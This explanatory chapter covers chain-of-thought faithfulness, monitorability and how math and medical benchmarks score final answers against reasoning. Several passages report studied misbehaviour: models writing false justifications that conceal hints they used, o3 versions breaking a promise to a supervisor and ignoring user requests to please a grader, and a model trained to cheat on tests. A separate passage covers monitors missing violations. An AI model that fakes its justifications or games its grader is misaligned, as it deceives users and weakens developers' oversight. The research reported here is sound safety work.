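An older result shows that reasoning traces can mislead even when the reward doesn't depend on them. In Anthropic's hint experiments of April 2025, described earlier, the models usually didn't mention the hints they had used. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports a further experiment in which the researchers rewarded models only for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

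In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A trace compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit some of what influenced the answer. Their objection doesn't cover inventing a justification, which is a different fault.

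In one study, researchers gave small models three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a label hidden in metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace failed the hint test if it didn't mention the hint, and at least 80% of traces failed. The researchers then applied two other tests to these traces. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single step and counts the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

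More attempts also made a mention more likely, at least for one kind of hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and black-square hints, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that some omissions come from brevity and others from real unfaithfulness.

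They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question *x* and trace *c*. Adding the hint turns the question into $x_h$, and the model's new trace is $c_h$. The direct and indirect effects are the averages of

$$p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

If the hinted answer's probability is 0.10 originally, 0.30 when only the hint is added, and 0.45 when only the new trace is substituted, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The traces therefore influenced the answer and were not just explanations added afterwards.

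This is a good reason not to treat a missing hint as proof of unfaithfulness, but it is less reassuring for someone reading a single trace. If a professor's opinion has biased the argument towards option C, the reader sees the biased argument but not the cause. The argument may be faithful in this sense and still invalid. The measurements are also imperfect, because the model used to detect mentions of the hint was often wrong. The team repeated two of the tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reported the same conclusions.

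Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they argue that a written rationale is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model, and they ask researchers who rely on one to report how they tested its faithfulness. They still want to keep traces for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much the hint tests prove.

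### Siding with the grader

Besides learning which steps to write, a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The difference doesn't show when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the two differ in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety.

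The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the model's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

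| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | If the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader made a difference of 16 points earlier in the run and 78 points late in it. A second set of tests used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions again sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve a grader. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

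Traces showed some of this behaviour. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the request. On the tests designed to detect this behaviour, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but did what it supposedly rewarded in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, therefore, they did so without discussing the grader.

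These experiments did not reward reasoning traces, and o3 is an old model that the team tested at stages before any safety training. Applying the results to judged reasoning is an inference, but a fairly direct one. A model that pursues approval will write sound steps where the judge can recognize them, and may write steps that are merely acceptable to the judge where it can't. The judge would score both equally well.

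### Reward the trace or leave it alone?

One reason to reward reasoning traces is that answer-only reward can reinforce a successful shortcut as strongly as a valid method. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, answer-only reward also made the written reasoning almost unreadable. Someone who receives a medical or legal argument needs it to be valid, so it makes sense to reward validity for that reader. The practical question is whether the judge can assess validity well enough.

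Developers who want to know what a model is doing have the opposite concern, that training could make its reasoning less revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several organizations, argues that readable reasoning can let developers notice a model's intention to misbehave before it acts. The paper warns that this opportunity may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. Rewarding acceptable reasoning clearly threatens it, because the reward would discourage traces that reveal something bad, which are the ones developers need to see.

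It is uncertain how much protection comes from leaving traces unrewarded. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over the form of their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to shape the text for a reader. By November, the company was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control, and that better base models and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Control over traces and the capacity for unwritten reasoning are imperfect proxies for how informative a trace is, but OpenAI concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

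Reasoning that wasn't rewarded in training can also mislead a monitor, so showing the monitor more text doesn't always help it. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases, and in other published tests the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

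The two aims conflict less if they apply to different texts. A model could reason privately, with no reward for the wording, and then write a separate explanation for the reader, which a judge grades. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using two models, one that reasons freely to reach the most accurate answer and another that turns that reasoning into a legible justification. They expect this to reduce the legibility tax and to avoid putting pressure on the private reasoning, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

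Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in its private reasoning, but its explanation divides top and bottom by 16. The explanation is valid, but a developer would have to read the private reasoning to learn that the model's actual method would fail on 12/24.

Separating the explanation from the private reasoning doesn't make the judge more reliable. Explanations graded for approval can still become polished but invalid arguments, and a separate explanation model can also write them for wrong answers. If a single model writes both texts, rewarding the explanation may indirectly change the private reasoning because both depend on the same parameters. Using separate models prevents this, but the explanation then comes from a model that did not solve the problem.

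## Benchmarks that score only the final answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the responses. Pandit and colleagues call mathematics the gold standard for measuring progress in reasoning, and note that most mathematics benchmarks count a response as correct if its final answer matches the answer key. People then treat the percentage of matching answers as a measure of reasoning ability without reading the reasoning.

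A score of 90% means only that the model answered 90% of the questions correctly under the conditions of that test. Treating the score as a measure of reasoning ability also assumes that the reasoning behind the answers was sound and that the model would do as well on other questions.

### Right answers to olympiad problems

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with answer-only rewards, to write solutions to 204 competition problems. Of these, 146 required an answer and 58 required a proof. A program checked the answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning with the help of reference solutions, and different annotators reviewed each label in three rounds. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, without gaps.

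| Source of problem | Questions | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (50%) |

The models answered 80.1% of the questions correctly but solved only 39.7% with sound reasoning. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning traces that were flawed, but its table gives that figure as the share of correct answers reached with sound reasoning, so the flawed share was 42%.

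Logical fallacies were the main error in 60% of the flawed solutions and guessing in 34%. Olympiad problems invite guessing, because the answer is often much easier to find than the proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, reproduce a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that asks for every positive integer *k* such that

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

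is an integer for all positive integers *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. A few more trials suggest that every even *k* works, and that is the right answer. An answer check would give full marks at this point, before any attempt at the hard part, which is to prove that no larger *n* breaks the pattern.

### Judges and a step-by-step verifier

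Guo and colleagues then tested whether models could find the flawed solutions. Their score, F1, differs from the one that *ProcessBench* uses. If a judge correctly rejects *TP* flawed solutions, wrongly rejects *FP* sound ones and misses *FN* flawed ones, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

ParaStepVerifier splits a solution into steps and joins fragments of fewer than 12 tokens to their neighbours. For each step, a model receives the whole solution but judges whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt lists kinds of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning. The verifier accepts a solution only if every step passes. The checks run in parallel, which kept the running time close to that of a single verdict.

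| Judge | One verdict | One verdict, with error list | Step by step | Step by step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

The best result was 83.4, with Gemini 2.0 Flash. This matched the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.3 with one verdict per solution, and cost about a tenth as much ($0.97 against $9.32). Nearly all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's improvement came from the list of errors, and it did slightly worse when it went step by step without the list.

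The scores are also less impressive than they look, because most of the solutions were flawed. The published figures imply that at least 59 of the 62 IMO solutions were flawed, so a judge that rejected everything would score at least 97.5 on that part and at least 72 overall. Several judges in the table scored lower. On the OpenMathReasoning problems, where sound and flawed solutions were about equally common, the figures imply that the best version of ParaStepVerifier caught 22 of 26 flawed solutions but also rejected 10 of 30 sound ones. If a verifier rejects a solution whenever it rejects one step, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would make it reject 23% of sound solutions with five steps, the median here.

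### The same contests graded as proofs

In early 2025, models rivalled top competitors on contests that score only answers, but they did badly when people graded their proofs. Petrov and colleagues found that no model reached 25% on the 2025 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best model released before that contest scored just under 5%. The paper describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions.

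Those proof problems were different from the answer-only ones, and perhaps harder. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) avoided this mismatch by grading both answers and proofs on the same 112 MathArena problems. The judges, mostly former IMO participants, were told to tolerate minor omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer scores, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

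These losses are much smaller than the loss of half that Guo and colleagues found, but they tested weaker models and probably used a stricter standard for soundness. Larger models don't reliably close the gap. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were steadily better at finding the right answer to inequality problems, but accuracy did not follow the same trend when the steps also had to be valid.

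By spring 2026, the leading models had largely closed the gap on contest problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports three results that are useful to compare. The answer-only score averages several contests, some of which use only problems chosen because earlier models had failed them, so the models' rankings are more useful to compare than their scores. The last column gives results on BrokenArXiv, a test that prompts models to prove statements from recent research papers that have been altered to make them false. A model passes by answering that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

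| Model | Answers only | USAMO 2026 proofs | Did not "prove" a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on USAMO proofs, though the USAMO has only six problems. GPT-5.4's proofs earned 95%, but it claimed to prove most of the false statements it was given. Contest problems don't test for this, because every statement a contest asks competitors to prove is true.

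The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the IMO in July 2026, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The IMO's organisers graded the models' solutions. Four other models had perfect scores in a test run by an investor, but the graders there were AI agents based on Claude, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

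Research problems remained harder. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians write problems from their own fields and grade the proofs. In an updated version, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on follow-up questions with a checkable answer but completely solved only 49% of the main problems. The 26-point gap is approximate because only 45 of the 77 problems have both parts. The graders found a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept in 10% of the models' solutions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten new research-level problems. Newer models have come out since both tests.

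### Who grades the proofs

Proof scores depend on the graders, which are increasingly models. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three models and then had people review every solution, which barely changed the jury's scores. GPT-5.4 alone would have graded nearly as well as the jury, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review. Because the reviewers weren't grading from scratch, they may have missed some errors that the jury missed.

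Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, are less optimistic. They planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO to produce 48 flawed solutions, each designed to earn a particular grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two expert annotators was 0.76, higher than the agreement between any of the 20 models and the experts. The two experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time, but were within one point 85% of the time.

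Both results may be right. A good proof with a planted error is still almost correct, while a model that fails a problem on its own may leave a more obvious gap. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

Cost also keeps answer-only tests in use. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, used problems with final answers instead of proof problems because accurate judges were too expensive and cheaper ones were either inaccurate or biased towards certain models. If a model can produce a formal proof, checking it doesn't require such a judge.

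### Diagnoses and the reasons for them

Medical exams have the same weakness, which shows when images are removed from the questions. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025) tested eight models on 233 questions, all with images, from Japan's board exam for diagnostic radiologists. The best model, o3, answered 72% correctly with the images and 67% without them. The images made a statistically significant difference for only two of the eight models.

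Most of a model's 72% score on a radiology exam was available from the text of the questions, so the score is weak evidence that the model can read scans. In the study, two radiologists, with 2 and 18 years of experience, also rated the legitimacy of four models' responses on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. These ratings add a lot because a reader with the scan in front of them can reject a description of something that isn't there, even if the diagnosis is right.

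*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025) uses a model judge to grade each response against rationales written by experts. In one of its cases, a response reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. In another, Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong answer after reasoning that was partly correct. Scoring only the final answer would give the first response full marks and the second none. However, a judge that relies on expert rationales may give no credit for a sound argument that the experts didn't think of.

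Better answers can even come with worse reasons, as they did in the medical student model that Jiang and colleagues trained on teacher traces.

### Correcting a score with an audit

Experts can read only a sample of the traces. Suppose a model answers 90% of a large test correctly, and experts find flaws in 20 of 100 randomly chosen traces with right answers. The estimated share of questions with both a right answer and a sound trace is then 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

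The sample leaves some uncertainty. If a share $\hat p$ of *n* traces is sound, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $\hat p$ = 0.8 and *n* = 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Multiplying by 0.90 gives 64% to 78%. This treats the 90% as exact. For a test of 500 questions, including the uncertainty in that figure would widen the range by only about a third of a percentage point on each side.

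Small audits provide much less evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that three model judges had accepted all 24 of the model's solutions to that year's IMO problems. Human experts read one solution to each of the six problems and gave each full marks. That is good evidence about those six solutions, but the formula gives a range of 61% to 100% for six out of six. Confidence in the other 18 rests mainly on the judges.

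The sample also has to be random. Flawed reasoning is more common on hard questions, so an audit of mostly easy ones would overstate the corrected score. It is safer to sample easy and hard questions separately and weight each group's result by its share of the right answers.

Auditors make mistakes too. Let *s* be the chance that they accept a sound trace and *f* the chance that they accept a flawed one. If they accept a share *q* of the sample, the corrected share of sound traces is

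$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Dekoninck and colleagues found that two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which gives a realistic error rate to use here. If each judge errs independently with probability *e*, then (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.904, so *e* is about 5%. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the corrected share is 0.75/0.90, or 83%, and the overall estimate rises from 72% to 75%. It rises because sound traces outnumber flawed ones, so more traces are wrongly rejected than wrongly accepted. The range widens slightly, to between 66% and 82%.

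| Auditors' errors | Sound and correct |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Reject 5% of sound traces, accept 5% of flawed ones | 75% |
| Reject 10% of sound traces, accept no flawed ones | 80% |
| Reject no sound traces, accept 25% of flawed ones | 66% |

The last case is especially worrying because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when one judge had overlooked an error. When both judges overlook the same error, they agree, so the 5% is probably too low for subtle flaws.

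The correction is larger if a model does the audit. The judge that Mang and colleagues used accepted 83.2% of sound solutions and 3.0% of flawed ones. If that judge had flagged the 20 traces, the estimate would be 86%, not 72%. But its error rates were measured on other problems and might be quite different on these. CoT-Pass@K applies a model judge to every trace, which removes the sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. With a small budget, it is better to have experts read some of the traces the judge accepts and some it rejects, and to estimate *s* and *f* from those.

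Experts also have to agree on what counts as a flaw. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, few of the errors in solutions with right answers undermined the argument, so a strict count includes many more flawed solutions than a lenient one. Which count to use depends on what the traces are for.

### When the answer is enough

An answer-only score is enough when people will use only the answer and the test resembles that use. Suppose a company has a model read invoices and enter the total in a spreadsheet. Nobody reads the trace, so a test on last month's invoices measures what the company needs to know. If the model relies on a shortcut, it does no harm while it works, but a new invoice layout could break it, and the company couldn't predict that from the old score.

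The final-answer score misleads people who read or reuse the explanation. A teacher who wants worked solutions for a class should go by the 72%, because a fifth of the solutions with right answers would teach students something wrong. The score can also mislead a developer choosing traces for training, or a patient deciding whether to trust a diagnosis because the reasons sound convincing.

A final-answer score also misleads when people take it as proof that the model has a general method. A model can get the USAMO problem about *k* right by testing small cases, then fail on a problem where the pattern breaks at *n* = 50. An audit would catch the missing proof, but even the audited 72% applies only to questions like those on the test. To learn how the model handles other questions, someone has to test it on them, including some with changed conditions and some, like those in BrokenArXiv,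 where the right response is that there is nothing to prove.
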